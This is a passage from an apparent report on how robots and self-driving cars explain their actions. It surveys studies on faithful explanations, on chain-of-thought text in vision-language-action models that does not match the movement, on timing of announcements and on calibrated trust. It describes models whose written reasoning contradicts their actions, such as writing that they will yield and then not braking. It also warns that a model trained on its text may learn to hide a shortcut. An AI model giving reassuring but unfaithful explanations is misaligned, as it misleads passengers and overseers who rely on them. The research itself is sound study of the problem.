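Love and colleagues measured how often this happens. They set up 20 situations with a TIAGo robot in a studio apartment. They knew the true cause of most problems because they had created it, for example by putting obstacles in the robot's path, shortening a time limit or giving the robot a faulty plan. With three versions of each task and three ways of asking about it, each method had to produce 180 explanations. Three of the researchers marked the explanations without knowing which method had produced each one.

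In the first method, a single language model read all the logs. The other two methods used five specialised explainers, one for each part of the robot's software, such as navigation or task planning. Some of these explainers used a language model and others used templates or calculations.

| Method | Names the root cause | Contains a false statement | Right cause and nothing false | Average time |
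|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language model reads everything | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 seconds |
| All five explainers answer, and a language model combines the answers | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 seconds |
| The software picks one explainer for the question | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 seconds |

Extra information evidently did harm. When the robot failed to move because it was plugged into its charger, the single explainer gave that as the reason. The combined answer also gave that reason but falsely added that the robot's plan had been wrong. A nurse who heard the combined answer would have no way to tell which part was true.

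The single language model did about as well as the specialised system on navigation and planning, where both relied on a language model. It did much worse at explaining why the robot had failed to get help, where the specialised system used the causal model. The advantage therefore came partly from calculating the cause before putting it into words. All the methods used the same fairly small language model, so a larger one might do better with a full set of logs. The experiment covered only one robot, and even the best method included a false statement in about one in 14 explanations.

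How engineers name things in the records also matters. Besch and colleagues tested their software for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm on 40 short exchanges in simulation, each run three times. With access to the robot's internal records, the software was right every time when the robot had failed to locate an object, and in 78.79% of cases when a condition for the action, such as an open door, was not met. In a separate test, where it suggested how to move the wheelchair for a better view, it scored 78.12%.

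Many of the errors about unmet conditions arose because the robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an Ikea bag. When the researchers added a short dictionary of such terms, accuracy rose to 92.42%. In an earlier trial, the model had concluded that a "greenish mug" was present because there was a green apple. The exact percentages mean little because there were only 11 exchanges about unmet conditions, but a maker can quickly fix this kind of error by giving things ordinary names.

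### Reasoning that a robot writes before it moves

A vision-language-action model may have no separate plan to read or reword. Many of these models instead write a chain of thought, a text that sets out their reasoning, before they produce a movement. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) promotes the Alpamayo driving model as one whose explanations make safety auditing possible. But the text may not cause the movement, even though it comes first.

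*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot actually chose its action. Writing a text can improve the action even if the text doesn't contain the robot's reasons for choosing it.

The difficulty shows up in the mathematics. Let *o* be what the cameras record, *z* the written reasoning and *a* the movement. The model produces both with the probability

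π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o).

The model first writes the text from the images, then chooses the movement from both the text and the images. It can therefore choose the movement from the images alone, without using the text. In a fully faithful model, all the information would pass through the text. The images would determine a description of the scene, the description a justification, the justification a manoeuvre such as changing lanes, and the manoeuvre the exact path.

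This leads to a strict definition of faithfulness. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right" in the text, the car must turn right, even if the images still suggest driving straight on. Foutter and colleagues found this too impractical to use directly as a training goal, so they checked whether the steps agreed with each other instead. A faithful model must pass this check, but an unfaithful one may also pass if it writes a coherent text and doesn't use it to choose the movement.

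One study compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that writes out its reasoning, from before and after a final round of training that improved its driving. An annotator compared the two versions' texts for 200 driving scenes and judged whether they fitted what was in the picture. If the text controlled the driving, better driving should go with better reasoning. The car's sideways position did improve most reliably where the reasoning had improved, but the driving often improved when the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. This is only indirect evidence that the model drives without relying on its text, and it depends on one person's judgements, but it makes the text hard to trust in an audit.

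They then built Pinocchio, a model that checks the written reasoning for contradictions. It tests five links:

- from the images to the description of the scene
- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the manoeuvre
- from the manoeuvre to the path
- from the justification directly to the path

The researchers trained Pinocchio on labels from another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four people also labelled 100 of the texts, and Gemini's labels matched the majority's in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. The researchers then trained a driving model to produce accurate paths and score well with Pinocchio, and compared it with models trained in other ways. The training scenes came from the United States, and the results below are for about 20,000 scenes in Germany.

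| What the training rewarded | Path error (lower is better) | All links consistent | Path fits the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating annotated examples only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Training for accurate paths alone made the reasoning more consistent, but it still contradicted itself, the scene or the path more than half the time. Pinocchio raised consistency by another 18 percentage points but made the paths about 4% less accurate. Even then, nearly four explanations in ten had at least one inconsistency. The model was trained to satisfy a checker that had learned from Gemini's judgments, and Gemini also judged the final results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases.

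In the last test, Gemini added hazards to pictures of 66 German street scenes, such as a fire on the road, a car coming the wrong way or a falling cyclist. The model trained with Pinocchio planned a suitable path in 21 scenes and wrote suitable reasoning in 12, but its path and reasoning matched in only five. In at least nine scenes, it planned a suitable path although its reasoning did not properly address the hazard. Alpamayo's path and reasoning matched in three scenes. Foutter and colleagues report this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of two scenes is weak evidence.

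The individual failures are more instructive than the totals. When a cyclist appeared in the road, the model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it needed to slow down, but sped up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, then steered without braking. A passenger who read either explanation would have been reassured while the car failed to brake. The test used AI-generated images, which none of the models had trained on, so all of them may have performed worse than they would on a real road.

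Written reasoning does have some influence on driving. *GridDriver* (2026) finds that changing the language changes the planned path in a model that ran on a research vehicle, although the text does not always match the scene or stay consistent. Training a model to improve the text is also risky, because a model that is penalised for disclosing a shortcut may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Pinocchio rewards consistency and doesn't penalise disclosure, but it still trains the model on its text, so the model could learn to write more convincingly without changing how it decides.

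### When the movement departs from the stated plan

A robot may also state a sensible plan and then fail to carry it out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, give the example of a robot arm that has to put a can of soup and butter in a basket. It writes "Now I need to pick up the soup" but picks up the cream cheese. They call this mismatch between the written plan and its physical outcome the embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap.

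On familiar tasks, one of the models wrote a correct plan every time, and most failures happened because the arm didn't follow the plan. The arm departed from the plan more often when the objects, instructions or camera angles were unfamiliar. For someone standing beside the robot, this makes the plan a poor guide to where the arm will go.

Their remedy, called SEAL, checks each movement before the robot makes it:

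1. The model writes the next step of its plan and generates ten possible sequences of movements for it.
2. A simulator predicts how each sequence would turn out.
3. A second model, GPT-4o, compares a picture of each predicted outcome with the written step.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The researchers compared SEAL with the same model without the check, with a model that writes no plan, and with an existing method that scores short stretches of movement. On familiar tasks, SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of attempts. On new combinations of familiar tasks, it did up to 15% better than the alternatives. Changing the background and the camera position lowered its success rate to 45%, which was still over 17% better than the next-best method. Generating more candidates helped, though with diminishing returns. With ten candidates, the whole procedure took about a third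 of a second.

All these tests were run in simulation, where the robot could try out its movements in copies of its own environment. A real robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and errors in either would weaken the check. GPT-4o also made mistakes, especially when objects hid each other or when success depended on exactly how the gripper touched something. If none of the ten candidates was good, the check could not produce a better one.

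With SEAL, the written plan influences how the robot moves, because a different plan would allow different movements. But the plan only describes what the robot is about to do. If the robot writes "Now I need to go through the dining room", SEAL can help make sure it goes there, but the reason for choosing the dining room may still be missing or wrong.

### Guessing the reason from video

The weakest method is to give a model a recording of the robot and ask why the robot acted as it did. The model has only the information a bystander would have. It may describe the scene correctly and give a sensible reason, but nothing connects that reason to the decision. It will also miss causes that the recording doesn't show, such as a breakfast setting or an obstacle that only the scanner registered.

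Besch and colleagues included this method as a comparison. They gave the same language model the camera image, the user's question and general information about the robot, but not the robot's records. For explanations, they even told it that the fault had to be either an object the robot had failed to register or a condition it had misjudged. It was still considerably less accurate in every test than the version with the records. If only video remains, for example after a robot's memory has failed, any explanation based on it should be labelled as a guess, and a robot should not present it in the first person as its own reason.

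People who watch robots also guess at the reasons for their behavior. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), an engineer at the driverless-car company Motional describes a test car that kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety operator assumed the cone was the reason, but when researchers took it away, the car still stopped in the same place.

### A planner that has to use its own explanation

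A display in the car showed the real reason, which was that the planner, the neural network that chose the car's path, had registered a stopped vehicle ahead that did not exist. The display was part of CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), which researchers from MIT and Motional presented in *Nature* in September 2026.

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net sits in the middle of the planner and translates the network's internal signals into concepts that people understand, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner must use these concepts to choose the path, and the display shows the same concepts to the driver. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled driving scenes, and trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions so that the car would drive much as before.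 Tomov puts the difference in driving performance at less than 1%.

The explanation is therefore part of the decision rather than added afterwards. Tomov writes that CW-Net's final stage acts *only* on the concepts, and this guarantees the link to the cause. A vision-language-action model, by contrast, can base its actions on the camera images rather than its text. If CW-Net's final stage also received other signals, the concepts would be only one of several influences on the decision.

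However, the guarantee applies only to the planner, not to the whole car. In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but CW-Net showed that it wasn't. MIT News reports that the planner's chosen path would have led to a collision and that a separate emergency system had braked. The driver was more careful around cyclists after that. The driver learned this because a concept was missing from the display, and an untrained passenger would probably not have noticed its absence.

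CW-Net can also explain only what its list of concepts covers. It could show that the planner had registered a stopped vehicle, but not why it had registered one on an empty road. A concept may also not match its name exactly. A signal labelled "close to cyclist" could also respond to pushchairs, for example. The car in these tests used an older, experimental planner with known weaknesses, and both published accounts come from the institutions that developed the method. Still, CW-Net shows that a neural planner can have a faithful explanation built in with little loss in driving performance. If a robot with a learned planner has nothing similar, a buyer can reasonably ask why.

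### Testing a reason by removing it

Removing the traffic cone was a simple version of a test that anyone with access to a simulator can run. Suppose the robot says it is going through the dining room because the corridor is blocked.

1. Load the recorded situation into the simulator and let the robot decide 100 times without changing anything. It should choose the dining room almost every time. If it doesn't, the simulator has not reproduced the decision, and the test can't continue.
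2. Remove the trolley, leave everything else as it was, and let the robot decide another 100 times.
3. Compare how often it chooses the dining room.

If the robot takes the corridor in 95 of the 100 runs without the trolley, the trolley was a cause of the detour. If it takes the corridor in only ten, the trolley made little or no difference, and the explanation was unfaithful. The size of the effect is the share of runs with a detour when the trolley is present minus the share when it is absent. If the robot made the detour in 98 of 100 runs with the trolley, the effect is 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93 in the first case and 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08 in the second.

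A hundred runs are enough to tell these cases apart. Allowing for chance, 95 changes out of 100 suggest a true rate between about 89% and 98%, and ten changes suggest a rate between about 6% and 17%. A result near 50 would mean that both the trolley and something else affected the decision, and the robot's answer should mention both. A conventional route planner may always give the same answer to the same input, in which case repeating an identical run adds no information. The tester should then vary the robot's position and the timing slightly between runs.

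The test can give the wrong answer when there are several sufficient causes. For example, a trolley may be standing in a corridor that the robot's map also marks as closed for cleaning.

| Trolley in the corridor | Corridor closed on the map | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Dining room |
| No | Yes | Dining room |
| Yes | No | Dining room |
| No | No | East corridor |

If the tester removes only the trolley or only the closure, the robot still avoids the corridor, so the simple test would suggest that whichever one was removed was irrelevant. The robot takes the corridor only when both are removed. When there is more than one plausible cause, the tester should therefore remove them separately and together, and also add each one to an otherwise clear corridor.

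All four runs together don't show which cause the robot acted on that morning. If the robot read the map first and turned back before its scanner could reach the trolley, the trolley would have been enough to cause the detour but didn't cause it. The order of the checks in the log shows whether this happened. The log and the test therefore complement each other, since the log records what the robot registered and when, and the test shows whether that affected its route.

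**Simulator error** is harder to rule out. A simulated scanner is usually cleaner than a real one, and may leave out glare, dust or a loose cable. The unchanged runs reveal some of these errors, since a robot that turned back because of glare won't turn back in a simulation without it. They don't reveal errors that appear only once the trolley has gone. For example, the real floor behind it might be wet and reflective, while the simulator shows it as dry. Repeating the test a few times in the building with a real trolley can help find these errors.

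When a robot decides from camera images, the tester may have to edit the trolley out of a picture, and the edit itself can affect the decision. As a control, the tester can use the same software to remove something irrelevant, such as a potted plant. If that also changes the route, the editing is probably the cause. The edit may also accidentally remove something besides the trolley, such as a porter standing next to it, in which case the robot may have been responding to him.

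The test examines only one reason on one occasion. A model that guesses from video will often name the right cause, because the obvious cause is usually the real one. To judge the method, the tester needs situations where the obvious cause isn't the real one, such as a trolley in a corridor that the robot was going to avoid anyway. If the robot writes its reasoning before it acts, the tester can also change "the corridor is blocked" to "the corridor is clear" in the text and see whether the robot's route changes. If the route stays the same, the robot didn't base it on the written reasoning, though it may still have had good reasons for it.

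### Leaving things out and making things up

Making sure an explanation gives the real cause is only worthwhile if ordinary users should be told the true reason. Sheh and Monteath would accept giving them a more agreeable reason instead of the true one if it fits the robot's visible behaviour, but IEEE 7001 requires honesty.

The permissive view has some merit. Nobody can state the complete cause of a neural network's decision in a sentence, so any usable explanation will differ from it. People often explain their own behaviour without knowing its real causes, as Sheh and Monteath note, and others still get along with them. A resident who only wants to know that her medicine has come may be no worse off with an approximate explanation. If the robot always behaves in a way that fits that explanation, it is hard to say at what point she is harmed.

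But the argument holds only if the robot never surprises her, and explanations matter most when robots surprise people. Sheh and Monteath themselves write that post-hoc rationalisations are of limited use for predicting what a system will do in situations nobody has yet observed. A nurse who uses the robot's reason to decide who should carry the next dose is predicting what the robot will do, though she is an ordinary user and not an investigator. So the exception covers far fewer people than it seems to.

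The two sides are closer than they appear if we separate simplifying from misstating. A simplified explanation is incomplete but true, while a misstatement adds something false. Sheh and Monteath accept that even an introspective explanation is true only at a particular level of abstraction, so a short answer can be as faithful as a long one. The resident's answer, "Something was in the way", passes the removal test because the robot would not have taken a detour without an obstacle.

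A small change of wording can make an explanation false. If a robot went through the dining room because the corridor was crowded and would have been slower, "The corridor was blocked" is false, and a nurse might send someone to clear an obstacle that isn't there. "The other way was quicker" is true and just as short. An explanation can also mislead by leaving out the main cause. If a trolley delayed the robot by one minute and a failing battery delayed it by three, naming only the trolley is literally true, but it gives the nurse no reason to have the battery checked.

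Even when the truth would hurt someone, which is the strongest case for a made-up reason, the robot can leave out details instead of lying. Suppose it was late because it stopped outside room 9, where staff were trying to revive a resident. It should not tell the neighbours this, but it could say "I had to wait on the way. Your medicine is here." An invented story about a trolley would also spare them the worry, but it would protect the resident no better, and the neighbours could discover it was false if somebody mentioned that the corridors were empty.

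Sometimes the robot has no record of why it acted, as may happen with a vision-language-action model. It can still say what it did and what its sensors detected: "I went through the dining room. My scanner detected something in the east corridor, but I can't tell whether that was why." The robot need not volunteer this answer to residents, since few would like it, but a nurse who hears it knows to check the corridor before sending the next dose.

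## Choosing when to explain

A true explanation can help someone prevent a problem if she hears it early enough; otherwise it can only help her understand the problem afterwards. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines timing by comparing the time of the explanation, t_E, with the time of the event it explains, t_X. The explanation comes before the event if t_E < t_X, during it if t_E = t_X, and after it if t_E > t_X. For robots, it helps to divide explanations after the event further, because an apology straight after a mistake, an answer to a question and a weekly summary serve different purposes.

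| Timing | Good for | On the medicine round |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Preventing collisions and surprise, and letting someone step in | "Turning left", as the robot nears a crossing |
| During the action | Supervision | A light that stays on while the robot waits for a doorway to clear |
| Straight after | Repair after a failure or a fright | "Someone stepped out, so I braked", after a sudden stop |
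| On request | Contesting a decision or clearing up a puzzle | The reason the medicine drawer stayed shut |
| In a later summary | Review | "Trolleys blocked the east corridor on three mornings this week" |

A robot that announces an action in advance may have already decided on it, so the announcement needs the same checks for faithfulness as any other explanation.

### Before or after the action

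In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) compared some of these timings in a driving simulator study of 32 people. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes in a fully self-driving car. Three times on each drive, the car did something unexpected but reasonable, such as changing lanes or taking another route. People rated their trust in the car after every drive and ranked the four drives at the end.

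| When the car explained | Example | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | Lower than with an explanation beforehand |
| Seven seconds before acting | "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." | Highest ratings |
| Within one second after acting | "Rerouted. Identified road obstruction." | Lower than with an explanation beforehand |
| Before acting, with a request for approval seven seconds later | "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" | Rated lower than a plain announcement, but ranked about as high |

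Taken together, the drives with an explanation before or after the action produced no more trust than the silent drive. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly among the four drives. People judged the car that asked for approval to be less intelligent than the one that announced what it would do.

*Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) gives a different account of this experiment. It describes explanations given seven seconds before, one second before and seven seconds after the action, and reports that earlier ones improved understanding. It cites a pilot study, *Explanations and Expectations* (Haspiel, Du and colleagues, 2018), which used the same timings as the full study, had only eight participants and found nothing significant. Neither the pilot nor the full study measured understanding or compared seven seconds' notice with one, so they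 don't show how much notice is best.

Lionel Robert, who worked on both studies, concludes that "explanations after the fact don't seem to do much" (University of Michigan School of Information's *It's easier to trust automated vehicles when we know what they plan*). That may be right about trust, but Du and colleagues cite an experiment in which a later explanation made people feel they understood the system better, even though it did not raise trust. The drives also involved different events. In the one with explanations afterwards, a truck ahead stopped abruptly, which may have unsettled people whatever the car told them. And because the car always acted sensibly, trusting it more was never a mistake.

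A robot may repair trust better by addressing a failure later than by addressing it immediately. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) had a robot guide people through a simulated office to a meeting room, then offer to lead them to an exit when a fire alarm went off. If the robot had taken a direct route to the meeting room, 71% of people followed it to an exit, compared with 24% if it had taken a roundabout route. Apologising or promising to do better immediately after the roundabout trip made no significant difference, but doing so during the alarm brought the share of followers close to that of the efficient robot. *When Should a Robot Apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) summarises the group's simulations: 40% of people followed the robot after an immediate apology or promise, and 79% after one made during the emergency.

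For a care home, this suggests telling the nurse about a late delivery when it happens, and repeating the relevant facts when she next has to decide whether to send the robot. "The east corridor is clear again" would be useful to her as she loads the next dose. But good timing makes false statements more persuasive too. People in the experiment also followed the robot when it told them "This exit is closer", although a marked exit nearby was about the same distance away.

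### What an interruption costs

Early explanations may be better, but Sakai and Nagai warn that explaining every action would far exceed what a user can take in. A test driver can watch a running display like the one in the Motional car because supervision is her job, but a nurse counting tablets has to stop to read a message.

The timing of interruptions matters as well as their number. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bailey and colleagues, in which a system interrupted people working at a computer. Those interrupted in the middle of a task took longer, made more errors and felt more anxious than those interrupted at natural breaks.

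*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested whether a vehicle could avoid such problems by speaking less. Forty-one people wearing virtual-reality headsets rode in a simulated self-driving car. They watched the road, did a counting task on a phone with regular breaks, or watched videos without a break. One version of the car spoke at every event. The other spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how much the event mattered and what the passenger was doing. Passengers found the selective version more appropriate and much less interrupting, and trusted it just as much. The researchers had chosen the best response to each of the six situations in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that a car or robot can work out for itself when to be silent.

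Too much silence also adds work, because people then have to keep checking on the robot. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a robot while classifying objects. They reported the lowest workload when the robot had learned when to alert them, and a higher workload when a fixed threshold triggered the alerts or there were no alerts at all. These alerts were requests for help, not explanations, but a nurse who never hears from a delivery robot is in a similar position to the people without alerts.

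People's stated preferences are an unreliable guide to how much a robot should say. In Wang's simulator study of 39 drivers, *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, participants preferred more information, although it might slow their response to hazards. By contrast, *What and When to Explain* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023), as summarised in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), found that passengers on a real road preferred explanations in risky situations to a continuous commentary. Wang's drivers might have had to respond to a hazard themselves, which gave them a reason to want information but also made distraction more dangerous.

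Constant narration probably does most harm by teaching people to ignore the robot. If a nurse's phone buzzes forty times in a shift and only two messages require action, she will soon stop looking. People can fail to take in even a single message. Robinette and colleagues excluded the 29% of their participants who could not identify afterwards what the robot had told them.

### Movement as a message

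A robot can also inform people through its motion, without interrupting them. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) distinguish *legible* motion, which lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, from *predictable* motion, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

Predictable motion maximises P(motion | goal), the probability of the movement given the goal, while legible motion maximises P(goal | motion). Suppose a robot approaching a crossing is equally likely to turn left or go straight on, so that

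P(left | motion) = P(motion | left) / [P(motion | left) + P(motion | straight)].

Suppose a robot in a corridor is equally likely to turn left or go straight on. If it drives down the middle, as it might in either case, an observer can only guess, and the probability of a left turn stays at 0.5. Now suppose it drifts left early, which it does 40% of the time before a left turn and 10% of the time when going straight on. The probability of a left turn then rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The drift makes the path slightly longer and less like what people expect, but it shows them sooner where the robot is going.

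Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test the distinction. Some watched videos of a simulated dot, a robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two objects close together, and stopped the video once they knew which one. Scores were higher for earlier correct answers and averaged 6.75 for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones, a significant but small difference. Others rated how well the movements matched their expectations. They rated the supposedly predictable path higher for the dot and the human arm but not for HERB, apparently because people disagreed widely about how such a robot would reach.

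In further tests, larger detours made the goal clearer up to a point, but people who saw an extreme detour were less confident about the goal and more likely to think that the robot was heading for neither object.

These people only watched, whereas an observer in a hallway is also walking, and cares less about where the robot will end up than about which side it will pass her on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth in a two-metre-wide hallway while a robot came towards them. They measured how long before the closest point of each encounter the person and robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance.

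| What the robot's motion signalled | Path settled before closest point |
|---|---|
| Its destination | 0.08 seconds |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 seconds |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 seconds |
| A passing side adapted to the person (two methods) | 1.16 and 1.63 seconds |

Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing, because people can already see that a robot in a corridor is going to the other end. Signalling a side helped even when the robot chose the side at random, so the benefit did not come only from giving way to the person. People still found the robot more competent when it adapted to them. In a second study, another 45 people answered questions about a recording while they walked. Their paths settled 2.35 seconds ahead with the better of the adaptive methods, compared with 0.81 seconds without a signal. They did not rate the robots differently,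 so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect.

Goyal and colleagues chose this measure after the experiment. Their participants were in their early twenties on average, and the robot moved at only a third of a metre a second. A resident with a walking frame can't step aside as easily, so a robot moving faster near her would have to show from further away which side it will pass on.

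### Lights and sounds for bystanders

A visitor can't tell what a robot will do from its motion if she is looking at her phone or is still around a corner. The EU duty to announce planned actions covers only operators, but she needs the announcement at least as much as a trained nurse does.

There is less evidence for lights and sounds than for motion. *Visual Proactivity* (2026) finds that visual cues about a robot's next action made handovers more efficient and predictable, but a person waiting to take an object is already looking at the robot. Sakai and Nagai mention research on using projection or augmented reality to show what a robot intends to do. Projection suits a care home better because visitors won't be wearing headsets, and people might see an arrow on the floor before the robot comes round the corner.

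A chime reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but it can also wake sleeping residents, and it does not show which way the robot will turn. A reasonable arrangement is a flashing light on the side the robot will turn towards, with a soft chime only at blind corners and when someone is close by. The home can test the light by asking a few visitors which way they expect the robot to go. If they take a flashing left side to mean "pass me on the left", the light is worse than no signal.

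### Three seconds before a crossing

Suppose the care-home robot, on its detour, is moving at 1 metre a second and is 3 metres from a crossing where a visitor is about to step out. It will reach the crossing in three seconds. At 150 words a minute, the twelve-word sentence "A trolley is blocking the east corridor, so I am turning left" takes 4.8 seconds to say, which is too long, but "Turning left" takes 0.8 seconds.

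The visitor also needs time to react. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) measured an average of 2.58 seconds between a one-word instruction and the player's response in a screen game with 17 players. With that delay, even saying two words and getting a response takes 3.4 seconds, which is too late, so the robot has to slow down first. If it brakes to half a metre a second over one second, it reaches the crossing after about 5.5 seconds.

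Having a language model write the words adds further delay. In Love and colleagues' tests, one language model reading all the logs took 7.9 seconds on average, and a specialised explainer took 1.7 seconds. Those times are for complete explanations, and a newer model might need less for two words, but delays of this length quickly use up the time available.

| Message | Preparing | Speaking | Reacting | Total | Time available |
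|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence, full speed | 0 s | 4.8 s | 2.6 s | 7.4 s | 3 s |
| "Turning left", full speed | 0 s | 0.8 s | 2.6 s | 3.4 s | 3 s |
| "Turning left", slowing down | 0 s | 0.8 s | 2.6 s | 3.4 s | 5.5 s |
| The same, from the specialised explainer | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 2.6 s | 5.1 s | 5.5 s |
| The same, from one model reading all logs | 7.9 s | 0.8 s | 2.6 s | 11.3 s | 5.5 s |

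Warnings should therefore be short recordings that the planner triggers directly. The robot slows, drifts to the left, flashes its left light and says "Turning left". It explains the reason for the detour only if someone asks later, and a language model can take longer to produce that answer.

Slowing down is a signal, but an ambiguous one. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, people took a robot's slowing or stopping as a cue to step in. A nurse who sees the robot slow down silently may walk over to see what is wrong, and a two-word explanation saves her the trip.

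The time allowed is optimistic for a care home. Bairy and colleagues' players were expecting instructions and only had to press a key, and some took longer than the average. Someone with a walking frame may need several more seconds. The robot must therefore be able to stop before the crossing even if nobody responds, and its maker should not rely on the announcement to prevent a collision.

### Late messages and broken announcements

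The same reasoning applies to delays, although the time available is measured in minutes. The latest useful time for a message is the deadline minus the time the person needs to act. If the medicine is due at 8:05 and the nurse needs two minutes to bring a dose herself, she has to know by 8:03. A message at 8:04 lets her reassure the resident but comes too late to prevent the delay. The deadline is less obvious for some decisions. If a resident's drawer stays shut because the robot failed to recognise her, she needs to hear at once that a nurse can overrule it. A detailed explanation of the failure can wait until she or her family asks.

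A message can also come too early. Robots revise their plans as people move, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that abrupt replanning can violate people's expectations even when the goal is clear. Suppose the robot says "Turning left", the visitor steps to the other side, and the robot then swings right to avoid a child. The visitor is now in its way because she believed the announcement. A robot can gradually correct a slight drift to one side, as Goyal and colleagues' adaptive methods did, but it can't take back a spoken announcement as smoothly.

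The planner should therefore commit to a turn before the robot announces it, and abandon the turn only for safety. If that happens, the robot should stop and say "Stopping" before it moves again. Makers can choose a lead time by checking their logs for how often the robot did what it had announced at each lead time. If it followed through on 99 in 100 announcements made two seconds ahead but only 85 in 100 made seven seconds ahead, the seven seconds that worked in Du and colleagues' simulator would be too long for this robot.

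### When to speak up and when to wait

People often welcome unprompted help from a robot. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), 18 people built a coloured tower from memory, alone or with a robot that fetched bricks. Two thirds preferred the robot to bring bricks and point out errors unprompted, even though its help made the task take longer. But these people shared a task with the robot and wanted help with it, so their preference may not extend to a nurse who is changing a dressing while a robot makes a delivery.

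A robot can decide by going through these questions in order:

1. Could someone get hurt or have to move out of the way within the next few seconds? If so, it slows down, signals and says two or three words.
2. Would someone act differently if she knew, and is she unlikely to find out in time by herself? If so, it tells her before the latest useful moment, and waits for a break in her work if one comes before then.
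3. Has it just done something, or is it about to do something, that will surprise a person who is present? If so, it gives the reason in one short sentence, since surprise is a good sign that she wants one.
4. If none of these applies, it stays silent, saves the reason and answers when someone asks.

Under the second question, the trolley sends the nurse a message because she can't see the corridor and may want to carry the dose herself. The message can't wait for her to finish another task, since the dose is due in minutes. Under the first question, the visitor at the crossing gets the message "Turning left". The resident has been waiting and may be worried, so when the trolley arrives it tells her, without being asked, that her medicine is here and that something was in the way. When the trolley takes its usual route and arrives on time, it has no reason to explain anything.

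The second question is the hardest for software, because the robot has to guess what people know and what they would do. The home can start with a short list of events that always justify a message, such as the two-minute delay already in its contract, and review the list after a month. Messages that nobody has acted on can move to the weekly summary. If nurses keep asking about something too late, the robot should alert them to it.

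## Testing whether explanations lead people to trust the robot correctly

Explanations should produce calibrated trust, so a test has to show whether people follow the robot when it is right and override it when it is wrong. A nurse can understand a true, timely explanation and still rely on the robot too much. More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the robot too little before. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman and Shah, 2020) makes this point against research that treats more trust as the goal.

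They also distinguish trust in a robot as a whole from trust in what it does in a particular situation. Their example is a partly self-driving car that has learned mostly from motorway driving and so deserves more trust on a motorway than in a city. Similarly, a nurse may be right to trust a delivery robot to find the room but wrong to trust its arrival estimates during the breakfast period. A single trust score would not show this difference.

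### Measuring trust and reliance

Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire. A common one asks people to rate statements about a robot's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 7. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, describe how researchers adapted it from a questionnaire about company managers. For example, a statement about how well top management does its job became "The robot is capable of performing its tasks". These ratings are quick to collect, but they measure attitudes, and people don't always act on their attitudes.

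The alternative is to count how often people follow the robot's recommendations. One overall rate is not enough, because a person who follows 80% of recommendations may be ignoring the bad ones or ignoring some at random. A tester therefore needs two rates:

- *r*, the share of right recommendations that people follow
- *w*, the share of wrong recommendations that people follow

The gap *r* − *w* measures how well people can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and a gap of zero means they can't. Working robots make few errors, so the tester usually has to plant some to measure *w*. Sanneman and Shah recommend using both a questionnaire and a behavioural measure.

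### One hundred recommendations

Suppose a robot gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. An outcome is good if someone follows a right recommendation or overrides a wrong one. Without explanations, people follow 70% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones. They therefore follow 56 right recommendations and override 6 wrong ones, for a total of 62 good outcomes.

| Explanations | Right ones followed | Wrong ones followed | Good outcomes | Gap |
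|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 62 | 0 points |
| Persuasive | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 74 | 0 points |
| Informative | 68 of 80 (85%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 82 | 55 points |

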